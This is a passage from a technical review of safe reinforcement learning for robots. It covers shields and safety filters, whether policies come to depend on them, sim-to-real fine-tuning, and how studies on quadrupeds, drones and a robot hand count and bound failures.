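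Policies trained this way kept their safety constraints on two real robots and did better than the alternatives on both safety and performance. The robots did not learn on hardware, so this evidence covers only the step before fine-tuning. The proof also requires the penalty to exceed the true mismatch, which it may not do if the simulators share an error.

This caution may reduce reward by making the policy avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. SOOPER can recover that reward by learning on the robot, so the two methods complement each other. However, Wendl and colleagues did not attribute the simulator-trained policy they used on the real race car to *SPiDR*, so the evidence for combining the methods comes from simulation.

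In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), Hsu and colleagues train a policy in one simulator, then fine-tune it in a more realistic one before deploying it on the robot. According to *SPiDR*, the "lab" stage is also simulated, so the method is evidence about preparing a policy, not about learning on the robot. *SPiDR* also mentions Kaushik and colleagues (2022), who use data from the real robot only to choose among policies already trained in simulation. The robot tries policies chosen to be safe and keeps the best, so no bad update can damage the policy, but the result can be no better than the best policy in the collection.

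### Testing a policy in many plausible models

SOOPER needs a suitable penalty for uncertainty and bonus for exploration. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such penalties make robots too cautious and that the bonuses need careful tuning. Their method, SBSRL, draws a set of models consistent with the data so far and accepts a policy only if it stays within the safety budget when simulated in every model. If a car's planned route misses the tyres in nine models but hits a tyre in the tenth, the algorithm has to change the route.

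Exploration also becomes a constraint, which requires the policy to gather a minimum amount of information in each episode. If the policy with the highest expected reward already gathers enough, the robot uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the robot gives up some expected reward to explore.

This is closer to constrained optimization than to a shield, because the algorithm applies the check when it chooses a policy for the next episode, not at every control step. Testing many models of the robot should catch more errors than enforcing the budget for a single best guess. But if something unexpected happens mid-episode, a cost budget for the whole episode offers no protection until the next one. SOOPER's running total does respond within the episode, because each collision tightens the test for the remaining steps.

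The guarantee for SBSRL depends on at least one of the sampled models being close to the real robot. With $M$ samples, this holds with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi)}\right)}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the real robot departs from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as engineers demand a closer match. With $\delta=0.05$ and illustrative values of 1 for both $B$ and $\phi$, a robot with six state variables needs about 24,000 models, and one with twelve needs about 200 million. Vignola and colleagues regard the bound as a worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. The safety of the practical version then rests on experiments, as it does for SOOPER.

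SBSRL also needs to start from a policy that keeps the cost below the budget by some margin under every model that is plausible at the outset. Vignola and colleagues report that the method learned safely both in simulation and on real hardware. Their team at ETH Zurich includes Wendl and As, who also led the SOOPER work, so this result does not independently confirm SOOPER's success.

### Reachability on a wheeled robot

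All these methods learn a model of the robot and estimate danger from it. For a simple wheeled robot, engineers can instead write down an approximate model and compute the danger in advance. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes the worst disturbances that the model allows and computes, for every state, whether the robot can still avoid the obstacles. The shield lets the learner policy drive freely within the states where it can, and takes over at their edge with the control that best avoids the obstacles.

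This computation covers as many future steps as necessary, unlike the one-step limits that could leave a robot trapped between obstacles. It fails for a quadruped because it needs a table with a value for every combination of state variables. A slow wheeled robot needs only three variables for its position and heading, so with 100 values for each, the table has a million entries, compared with $10^{24}$ for twelve variables.

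Shih, Meier and Rai note in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that computing a robot's set of safe states is slow, so engineers often do it in advance and assume they know the robot's dynamics perfectly. Relying on this set can become dangerous when the real dynamics differ. Their method learns a safe policy in simulation, starts with a conservative safe set, and updates the set as the robot gathers information.

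In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) start with an approximate model of the robot, measure how far the robot departs from it in ways that matter for safety, and make the shield more cautious where those departures occur. For instance, if the robot turns less sharply than the model predicts while approaching a wall, the shield should take over earlier on such approaches without becoming more cautious elsewhere in the room. A single safety margin wide enough for the worst mismatch would restrict the robot everywhere.

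The method works with any off-policy algorithm. Lu and colleagues used it while a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, learned in the real world, and they report that it needed "minimal human intervention". That could mean one rescue or several, and measuring how much the shield contributed would require comparing the same robot's rescues per hour with and without it. A Turtlebot is slow and light enough that a person can usually catch it in time, which is not true of a car that makes 60 decisions a second.

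## After training, does the policy avoid danger itself or depend on the shield?

A robot that practises with a shield can end up with any of three different policies. Suppose a shield brakes a race car whenever its approach to a corner looks too fast. The car may learn to brake early by itself, so that the shield rarely acts. It may learn to arrive at full speed every time and rely on the shield to brake. Or the shield may brake so early that the car never discovers a faster line and still takes the corner slowly when training ends.

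The car may get through training without a crash in all three cases, so engineers can't distinguish them by counting crashes. They also need to know how the intervention rate changed over training and how often the car fails with the shield off.

| Outcome | Intervention rate late in training | Failures with the shield off | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy avoids danger itself | Low | Few | Good with or without the shield |
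| The policy relies on the shield | Often still high | Many | Good only with the shield |
| The policy is timid | Usually low | Few | Poor with or without the shield |

The intervention rate alone can be misleading. It fell almost to zero in the A1's efficient gait, which suggests that the robot had learned to stay within the limits, but a shield that intervenes on one step in a thousand could still be preventing a fall each time. A high rate can also come from strict limits, or from exploration noise that pushes an otherwise safe action past them. Switching the shield off tests dependence directly, but it doesn't show whether the policy is overly cautious, because a car that crawls round the corner is safe without its shield too. Detecting excessive caution requires a comparison with a policy trained under a looser shield.

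### A drone with its shield switched off

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran the shield-off test on the simulated Crazyflie policies trained with different penalty weights $w$. They trained each version five times and flew the policies with and without the shield from 100 starting points that the shield had certified as safe. The returns are again out of 250.

| Training | Return with the shield | Return without the shield |
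|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No shield, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Shield, $w=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Shield, $w=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, $w=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Shield, $w=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the best return behind the shield, trained with a penalty weight of $w=1$, could barely fly the figure-eight without it. At $w=10$, the average return was the same with or without the shield, and it was 3.4 points below the best, well within the spread of about 14 points. In this experiment, a tenfold larger penalty removed most of the policy's dependence on the shield without measurably lowering its return.

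With the shield off, every policy broke the position limits, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. Equal returns do not show that the policy at $w=10$ was safe by itself, because the return measures how closely the drone follows the path, and part of that path lies outside the limits. This is also why policies trained without a shield scored higher with it off. The return at $w=10$ varied by 50 points without the shield, compared with 14 with it, so some flights probably went badly.

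Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that engineers should leave the shield on, even after training with a penalty. They kept it on during their flights on the real Crazyflie, so those flights don't show how the policies would have flown without it. Since the paper came out in October 2024, some researchers have kept the shield on after training, while others have used it only in training.

### When does dependence form?

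An earlier and larger experiment shows how unpredictable dependence on the shield is. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 simulated agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested the agents with and without a shield, which they call run time assurance. They used ten random seeds for each setting and evaluated every finished policy 100 times. The table gives the success rates for PPO with a shield that simulates its backup controller before allowing an action.

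| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the shield | Success without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The tasks may explain part of the difference. In docking, the craft has to arrive slower than 0.2 metres per second, and the shield enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres, so a policy can leave most of the braking to the shield. The pendulum policy is rewarded for staying upright, so it learns from the reward itself to stay away from the limit.

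The seed also affected whether agents trained under identical settings became dependent on the shield, so the average for 2D docking without the shield combines good and useless policies. A team that fine-tunes one policy on one robot can't tell from such averages which kind it has.

Agents depended on the shield more often when trained with PPO than with SAC, and less often when trained with a penalty. But the penalty made 2D docking less successful behind the shield, so it can reduce performance more than it did for the drone. Agents trained unshielded, but with a penalty for breaking limits, were consistently among the best when tested without a shield. Training that way lets the robot break the limits, which is acceptable in simulation but much less so on hardware. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a shield with a penalty where exploration has to be safe. Of their four kinds of shield,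 the one that switched to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe region worked best. They suggest that it left the agent more room to explore than shields that keep making small corrections.

### Training a policy to do without its shield

Some researchers treat the shield as a training aid. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019), an early example, starts with a supervisor that shares control with the learner, then reduces the supervisor's share step by step until the learner acts alone.

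In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead keep the shield at full strength throughout training and remove it at deployment. Their shield is a control barrier function, and their reward penalizes the policy both for proposing actions that break the function's limit on approach speed and for proposing actions far from the corrected one. They tested the shield and the reward penalty separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts.

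| Training | Success with the shield | Success without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the shield look the same when it is on and differ only when tested without it. Without the shield, the one trained without the safety reward did worse than a policy that had never had a shield. This is probably because the ordinary reward penalizes collisions, but the shield prevented them, so the policy never received the penalty.

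The policy's ability to avoid obstacles without the shield comes almost entirely from the safety reward, since adding the shield during training raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%. The shield helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%. It also prevented collisions during training.

Yang, Werner and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both the shield and the safety reward, and ran the real robot without a shield. It walked around obstacles that its velocity commands would have sent it into. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without either caught its feet and stumbled. They give no success rates for these runs. The result shows that avoidance learned in simulation can transfer to the real robot, but the G1 did not learn on hardware, so it doesn't show how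 fine-tuning there would affect that avoidance.

One reason to remove the shield at deployment is that a humanoid has limited computing power. Another is that a shield that relies on noisy position estimates may correct the wrong actions. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids to move while applying force to objects, removes both its shield and the related reward at deployment. The paper warns that the policy on its own does not inherit the shield's theoretical guarantee.

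### When a shield costs no final performance

A theorem supports keeping the shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and two co-authors, proves that a robot that learns behind a shield can become as good as the best safe policy if the shield is perfect in a precisely defined sense.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state it could lead to is still in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of such actions. A shield $\phi$ turns a proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$. It is perfect if, in every state of $\Omega^*$,

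$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The shield therefore never lets a dangerous action through and never changes a safe one. The second condition is what "sufficiently permissive" means.

The proof rests on a comparison of the options open to the robot. Because of the two conditions, the shield's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. For any estimate $V$ of the value of future states,

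$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}$$

On the left side, the robot can propose any action and the shield corrects it, while on the right side the robot chooses only among safe actions. The two sides are equal in every state, so the best return behind the shield equals the best return of any safe policy. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best behind the shield is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, as long as it runs with the same shield.

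The motor with a cap of 0.6 shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose 0.6 is the largest safe command and 0.55 is the best one. The policy can learn to use 0.55 because the shield doesn't change that command. If the cap were 0.4, the robot could never execute 0.55, however long it trained. If the cap were 0.8, the robot could execute 0.7 and fall.

The recovery action can be clumsy without affecting the result, because the best policy can always avoid it by proposing a safe action. But the theorem doesn't require the policy to do so, and it allows the policy to depend completely on the shield. If the best command were 0.6 itself, a policy that proposes 0.6 and a policy that proposes 1.1 would execute the same command and earn the same return. Both are optimal behind the shield, but only the one that proposes 0.6 is safe without it.

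It also requires that training start inside $\Omega^*$, that rewards be bounded, and that the robot's physics, its rewards and the shield not change over time. The learning algorithm must be one that would converge without the shield.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One shield simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could come almost to a stop. Training with this shield produced no violations in five runs per task. The other shield relied on a learned safety value and let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with ordinary SAC or constrained policy optimization. Both shielded policies matched or beat the returns of those two methods. A search over thresholds for the learned shield selected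 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other, which weakens the hope of building one shield and reusing it for every task.

### Do shields on real robots meet the conditions?

No shield in the hardware experiments described so far meets the theorem's conditions. The A1's limits break both requirements for a perfect shield, because they can fail to trigger when the robot is about to tip and can trigger when it is already swinging upright. The A1's fixed one-second recovery also blocked any safe action the learner policy proposed during that second.

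The race car's shield also does not meet the conditions, because Wendl and colleagues designed it to keep average costs within a budget, not to rule out every collision, and it becomes less restrictive as the car gathers data. The air hockey arm comes closest to meeting them because engineers can calculate its position accurately, but its controller slows the arm before it reaches a limit and so excludes some safe movements.

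A better shield would not solve every problem on real hardware. Battery voltage drops and motors wear, so the physics changes over time. The set $\Omega^*$ may even be empty, because if a strong enough push is possible, however unlikely, the robot has no state from which it can certainly avoid a fall. The theorem fits robots with disturbances of known maximum size. Its guarantee also applies only at the end of training, and it relies on convergence results for idealized algorithms, not for an hour of PPO on a quadruped.

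The theorem can still guide design because it identifies excessive caution as a cause of lost performance, as with the strictest speed limits in the simulated catwalk. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the shield more often from states near failure on paths that earned a high task reward, where an overly strict shield would most harm the task policy.

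### A robot that learns to work with its shield

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots and tests the approach on a Unitree Go2. In its touchdown game, two quadrupeds start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to cross the other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

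Their method, S2C, first trains a recovery policy and a safety critic against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The resulting shield then stays on while the task policies learn with a version of PPO. At each step, it searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one and falls back on the recovery policy if it finds none. The reward has no penalty for interventions, and the same shield runs at deployment. The task policy in *FAITH* also learns behind the shield without a safety term in its reward, so that safety and task performance don't compete within one objective.

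Wu and colleagues prove that, with perfect shields, neither player in the resulting equilibrium can gain by switching to another safe strategy. The theorem does not cover an opponent willing to play unsafely. In simulation, they matched S2C against such opponents, and the strongest policy in the pool had a win rate against S2C 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The equivalent margin for the other methods was 54 to 75 points.

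The experiments compared S2C with policies trained without a shield, testing those policies both with and without one. In the symmetric game, where both robots attack, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the shield to the other policies raised their share of violation-free games by up to 22.4 points. Their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and ended between 40.5% and 53.5%.

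Adding a shield only after training was less successful in the version with one attacker and one defender. The policy trained by ending episodes at each violation won 68.1% of its games without the shield but only 46.0% with it, and its share of violation-free games hardly changed. Wu and colleagues explain that such policies keep proposing actions that the shield blocks.

On the real Go2, each method played ten trials as attacker and ten as defender against a human opponent. An attacker succeeds by crossing the line, and a defender succeeds by lasting until time runs out.

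| Trials out of ten | Attack: successes | Attack: no violation | Defence: successes | Defence: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty for violations | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Self-adjusting penalty (Lagrangian) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

S2C did best overall, but its lead over the policy trained by ending episodes is small for so few trials. The hardware comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with a shield, because the other four policies ran without one. Even with its shield on, S2C had three violations in 20 trials. The defender trained with constrained policy optimization had no violations in ten trials because it was timid and never seriously contested the human attacker.

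This training was all in simulation, and Wu and colleagues do not report how the S2C policy plays without its shield. They say the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides, but they also credit the shield with braking or steadying the robot near danger, which let tactics such as feints and sudden stops emerge earlier in training. It is unclear whether the robot can complete these tactics without the shield.

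### Keep the shield or train without needing it?

If the shield always stays on, the policy's dependence on it may be harmless or even helpful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses each command and how long to wait before the next one. With the shield, it could wait longer and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than a policy without one. Penalizing reliance on the shield might have removed that benefit.

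Keeping the shield also helps well-trained policies that seldom fail without it. The point robot with the safety reward failed in 1.0% of layouts with its shield and in 7.3% without it.

A policy that depends on the shield will fall more often, even if nobody ever switches the shield off, because recoveries sometimes fail. On the A1, roughly one in 300 did. At that rate, another robot whose policy needed rescuing once a minute would fall about every five hours, and one whose policy needed rescuing once an hour would fall about every 300 hours. The shield can also stop working, for instance when a tracking camera loses the robot. Engineers may also replace it or change its limits, so that the policy faces limits different from the ones it learned to depend on.

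The evidence favours training with a penalty large enough that the policy can avoid danger without the shield, and keeping the shield on anyway. On the drone, this had almost no downside. In spacecraft docking, the penalty lowered success with the shield on in two dimensions but raised it in three, so the penalty's size has to be chosen by testing with the shield on and off.

No published study appears to test whether a robot policy trained in simulation and then improved on hardware behind a shield can avoid danger without the shield. The closest case is *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), in which a policy learned to drive a physical car round a track. A supervisor predicted the car's next state and, if it was unsafe, steered back toward the middle of the track. After training, the researchers removed the supervisor to show that the car could drive safely alone. The policy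 had not trained in simulation first, and the track's clear centre line gave it a simple way to stay safe.

A legged robot could take the same test while attached to slack safety ropes, like those that protected the B1. The A1's two-leg balancing task would be the most informative to test, since the recovery policy still controlled most of the steps when training ended.

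## Which failures remain under a shield, and how well are they measured?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery policy could not always keep the A1 from falling, and they attribute this to both the policy and the trigger. They don't say which caused each fall, which matters because a late trigger needs tighter limits and a weak recovery policy needs more training. The table sorts the remaining failures by cause and gives a case for each where one exists.

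| Cause | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires too late or not at all | The recovery policy was inactive during every violation on the da Vinci surgical robot | Real robot |
| The recovery policy cannot save the state | A recovery policy sometimes failed to keep the A1 upright | Real robot |
| The switch unbalances the robot | A pacing quadruped fell in 9.5% of attempts, partly because its recovery policy used a different gait | Simulation |
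| The harm lies outside what the shield checks or can correct | A Go2's swinging legs hit obstacles although its planned footholds were clear | Simulation |
| The sensors or the state estimate are wrong | A robot hand kept dropping a wineglass that it saw through a depth camera | Real robot |
| Motors wear or overheat | None reported | None |

A log of which controller was active records whether the trigger fired, but not whether it fired in time. To find out, engineers would have to restart the recovery policy from earlier recorded states, probably in simulation, and see which ones it can still recover from.

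### Drops with and without a filter

Two hardware studies from 2026 tested shields around frozen simulation-trained policies. Neither trained anything on the robot, so they are evidence about shields but not about fine-tuning. Freezing the policy makes the shield's effect easier to measure, though, because nothing else changes between runs.

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, published in October, a four-fingered hand with 16 motors moves an object toward one target pose after another. The filter is a second network that adds a correction $\delta$ to the policy's 16 commands, each between −1 and 1. In simulation, it earned the following reward at every step:

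$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}$$

The filter gets a reward of 1 when it leaves a command unchanged. With $w=0.5$, the value used in the main hardware test, correcting every motor by 0.5 gives a reward of 0.89. Dropping the object ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, so the filter learns to give up a little reward now to keep hold of the object.

This filter can adjust every command, rather than taking control at a trigger and handing it back later, so an intervention rate would not be very informative. The researchers instead report the typical size of the correction, which was 7% to 15% of the command limit on the real hand.

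The hand was tested with motion-capture cameras tracking the object, and again with only a depth camera on the wrist. In each setup, it attempted the same 1,200 goals with and without the filter, with ten seconds for each goal. The table lists the drops.

| Drops in 300 goals per object | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Wrist camera, no filter | Wrist camera, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
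| Lightbulb | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | 7 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Knife | 4 | 1 | 22 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 3 | 1 | 51 | 40 |
| All | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |

With motion capture, the filter cut drops by 75%, from 16 to 4. If the filter had made no difference and the drops were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 85 experiments. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

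The filter also made the hand worse at its task. With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops but reduced the number of goals reached from 1,142 to 1,098. That trade is worthwhile for a fragile object such as a wineglass, but not for one that a drop wouldn't damage. The filter doesn't receive the goal as an input, so it can't distinguish risky movements that help reach the goal from those that don't.

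With motion capture, the real hand dropped objects less often than the simulated one even without the filter, so the filter does not explain that difference. With the wrist camera, the unfiltered real hand dropped them slightly more often than the simulated one. The relative reduction in drop rate is better evidence for transfer. Averaged over the four objects, the filter roughly halved the drop rate in simulation and reduced it by about as much or more on hardware.

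The researchers observed that many drops are hard to anticipate. An object in an apparently stable grasp can slip after a barely visible change in a finger's motion, which is a problem for any shield that relies on advance warning. In simulation, they also tested a shield that switched to a fallback policy when a safety critic predicted a drop. With the rubber duck, the drop rate was 9.1% without a shield and 8.2% with this one, while the share of goals reached fell from 92% to 79%. A stricter setting lowered the drop rate to 5.7%, but the share of goals reached fell to 61%.

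### When the camera is wrong

The hand dropped objects more than five times as often with the wrist camera as with motion capture. Even with its filter, the camera version dropped 46 objects, compared with 16 for the motion-capture version without a filter. In this experiment, better sensing prevented more drops than the filter did.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed the recorded camera images through the policy and compared its estimates of the object's pose with motion capture. For the duck and the lightbulb, the estimates were about as accurate as in simulation. For the knife and the wineglass, the estimated orientation was off by more than 45 degrees on 22% and 21% of steps, compared with 5% and 0.1% in simulation. The median position error for the wineglass grew from 10 to 16.5 millimetres.

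The filter reads the same depth images as the policy, so an image that misleads one may mislead the other. However, orientation errors don't fully explain the wineglass result, because they were about as common with the knife, and the filter still cut knife drops from 22 to 4. Wineglass drops fell from 51 to 40, a change small enough to be chance.

### Safe footholds, unsafe legs

Shirwatkar and colleagues published the other study in June. Their shield moves the Go2's planned footsteps away from obstacles. They show the real robot stepping between small objects and walking around a box and some poles, and write that "all hardware runs completed successfully". They do not report the number of runs, how often the robot touched something, or what happened without the shield. The hardware results therefore show that the system can run on a real quadruped, but not how many falls or collisions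 it prevents.

Their simulations are more informative. The shielded robot still touched obstacles on about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than with the unfiltered plan or with two simpler shields. Most of the remaining contacts came from swinging legs and from extra steps that the walking policy took between planned ones. The shield simulates the whole body and can predict such a collision, but it can only respond by choosing another foothold, and the policy still controls how the leg gets there.

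Running more search rounds per plan made the optimizer's plans safer but the robot less safe. The table shows this for one version of the optimizer.

| Search rounds | Violations in the plan | Time steps in contact | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 0.13 s |
| 3 | 9.1 | 28.6 | 0.26 s |
| 6 | 6.5 | 45.8 | 0.64 s |

The robot keeps walking while the optimizer searches. If it walks at half a metre per second, for example, it covers 32 centimetres during the longest search, so the plan starts from a position it has already left. On the real Go2, planning took about 0.2 seconds when the shield looked six footsteps ahead and 0.4 seconds when it looked eight ahead. Shirwatkar and colleagues consider this trade-off between looking further ahead and planning quickly fundamental to shields that plan in the background.

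### Failures the shield causes or misses

A shield that blends its corrections into the policy's commands avoids the sudden change of gait that unbalanced the pacing quadruped, but it can also stop the robot from doing its task. In one test, the arm swung the hand around while the fingers spun a lightbulb near the top of their reach. The hand kept hold of the bulb in 7 of 10 trials without the shield and in all 10 with it. But in 3 of the 10 shielded trials, the fingers barely moved and the bulb stopped turning. Counting only drops would capture the improvement but miss these stalls.

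The filter also did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. When the hand had to pick up the duck, turn it and stand it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. The researchers used a weaker filter setting here ($w=1.5$) and can't say for certain why the filter failed. These tasks also depended on scripted arm movements that could fail on their own.

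Shields also miss harm that the quantities they monitor don't capture. The hand's filter is trained only to keep the object within 30 centimetres of the hand. During the tests, an object sometimes hit the hand's USB cable and disconnected it, which the filter was not trained to prevent. The A1's limits cover its height, tilt and speed, so the robot could walk upright into a wall without triggering the recovery policy.

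Motor damage is the least documented cause. Neither of these studies reports a worn or overheated motor, nor do Yang and colleagues or Daneshmand and colleagues, and none of them describes a limit on motor temperature. The runs may just have been too short for such damage to appear. Smith and colleagues, who let an A1 fall without a shield, included repairs in their training times, so breakdowns do happen during learning. A hot or worn motor could also make other failures more likely, since a recovery policy may suddenly need full torque.

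### What zero falls shows

Yang and colleagues recorded no falls during 45 minutes of training on the efficient gait and 29 minutes on the catwalk. To see what this rules out, suppose that the robot falls at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour and that the falls are independent. The chance of no falls in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

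$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3.0}{T}$$

For the 74 minutes (1.23 hours) of testing, the upper limit on the fall rate is about 2.4 falls an hour. The true rate may be much lower, but the test was too short to show it. The limit is 4.0 falls an hour for the efficient gait alone and 6.2 for the catwalk alone. Ruling out a rate above one fall in ten hours would take 30 hours without a fall.

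Assuming a constant rate is optimistic because the policy changes with every update. If the rate varies, the calculation still gives an upper bound of about three expected falls in those 74 minutes, but it can't be used to predict falls in the next hour.

It also ignores differences between training runs. With another random seed, the policy might have gone through a bad update and fallen repeatedly. If each run has the same chance of including a fall, two runs without one are compatible with a chance of up to 78%. Daneshmand and colleagues report four trotting runs without a failure, probably in simulation, but four such runs are still compatible with a chance of up to 53%.

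Small counts above zero are also imprecise. Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls in 28 minutes of two-leg balancing, and Yang's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* gives the number as four. Four falls would be 8.6 an hour, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 an hour. With motion capture, the hand dropped the lightbulb twice in 300 goals without the filter and never in 300 goals with it. But zero drops in 300 goals is compatible with a drop rate of up to 1%, which is higher than the 0.7% measured without the filter.

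### One accident, several counts

The studies also count different events.

| Robot | What counts as a failure | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| A1 learning gaits | A fall | Total for each skill |
| Go2 learning to trot and jump | A fall, a collision or a joint pushed past its limit | Average per training run |
| Franka arm with FARL | A control step on which the state and action break a limit | Percentage reduction |
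| Simulated arm with FARL | An episode with at least one such step | Total per million steps |
| Race car with SOOPER | A cost above the budget | Average cost over five runs |
| Simulated Go2 among obstacles | A time step in contact with an obstacle | Average per episode |
| Robot hand | A goal during which the object falls | Total out of 1,200 |
| G1 humanoid with CoFiT | An operator stopping the trial | Total out of ten |

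Suppose a Go2's shin touches a box for a fifth of a second and the robot walks on. At 50 control steps a second, this is ten failures if each step in contact counts, one if each collision counts, and none if only falls or human rescues count. Under a cost budget, a gentle touch might use a small part of the allowance. No fixed factor converts between these measures, because their ratios change with the length and force of the contact.

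The studies also compare their methods with different baselines. The 75% reduction in the hand's drops is relative to the same policy without a filter. Yang and colleagues report 48.6% fewer falls in simulation, but relative to other learning methods, some of which had their own safety measures. Averaging the two percentages would therefore not give a meaningful estimate.

Two measures from the same experiment can give very different impressions of a shield's effect. With motion capture, the hand's filter cut drops by 75% but lengthened the average time to the first drop by only 39%, from 334 to 465 seconds. Each run ended after 500 seconds, and a run without a drop counted as 500, so the average could hardly rise further.

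Some interruptions aren't counted. When the hand lost its connection, the researchers reset it and repeated the goal without counting the attempt. They also reset the hand if the object got stuck, which they defined as two failed goals in a row with the object hardly moving. A stuck object is a residual failure because a person had to step in, but it isn't a drop. A filter that stalls the fingers could therefore reduce drops while increasing manual resets.

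### Laboratory conditions

Most of these runs were done in conditions that favour the shield. Daneshmand and colleagues worked on flat ground and measured the Go2's position and velocity with motion capture. Motion capture also tracked the SOOPER race car. Shirwatkar and colleagues tested on flat floors and gave the shield the position and shape of every obstacle. Such help can matter a lot. With the filter on, the hand dropped more than ten times as many objects when it used the wrist camera as when it used motion capture.

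There were also few training runs. Each A1 task seems to have had one hardware run, and the hand's policy for each object came from a single training run in simulation. The 1,200 goals per version are enough to measure those four policies well, but not to show how much a newly trained set would differ.

Studies also rarely measure how the robot performs without the shield. Yang and colleagues did not run the unshielded methods on the A1 because they fell too often, so there is no hardware figure for how many falls the shield prevented. Both methods that Daneshmand and colleagues compared on hardware used the shield. The hand study could run a full comparison because its failures did little damage and were easy to recover from. The knife, duck and wineglass were all 3D-printed plastic, and after a drop someone put the object back.

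### Which assumptions did anyone check?

Formal guarantees could make up for short experiments, but only if their assumptions hold on the robot. Yang and colleagues assume that their model $\hat T$ differs from the true dynamics $T$ by a bounded amount,

$$\lVert T-\hat T\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

and their proof also treats the dynamics as linear. They argue that the robot's motion is nearly linear over a sufficiently short step, which is reasonable between footfalls and less so at the moment a foot lands. They give no measured value of $\epsilon$ for the A1. The theorem concerns planning with this model, and on the real robot the shield did not use the model to decide on handback.

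The trigger's limits were tuned on hardware under a random policy, which tested the trigger and the recovery policy together, without any model. The test didn't cover states that only a trained policy reaches, such as those in two-leg balancing, the only task in which the real robot fell.

SOOPER's guarantee requires a calibrated model and a cautious policy that is safe from the start. The race car's costs stayed within the budget on average, which supports the guarantee's conclusion but doesn't test the model's calibration. The car could meet its budget even if the model's error bars were badly wrong in places it never drove. Engineers could test calibration directly by counting how often the car's next state falls outside the predicted range. Calibration matters because Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, tested in simulation, allowed violations while its model was poorly calibrated.

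A safe starting policy is easier to check, since engineers can run it alone on the robot and add up its safety costs. But a few runs without a failure give only a loose upper bound on its failure rate, as the 74 minutes do for the A1. Tests on one car also can't show that the policy is safe under every plausible model, which the proof requires.

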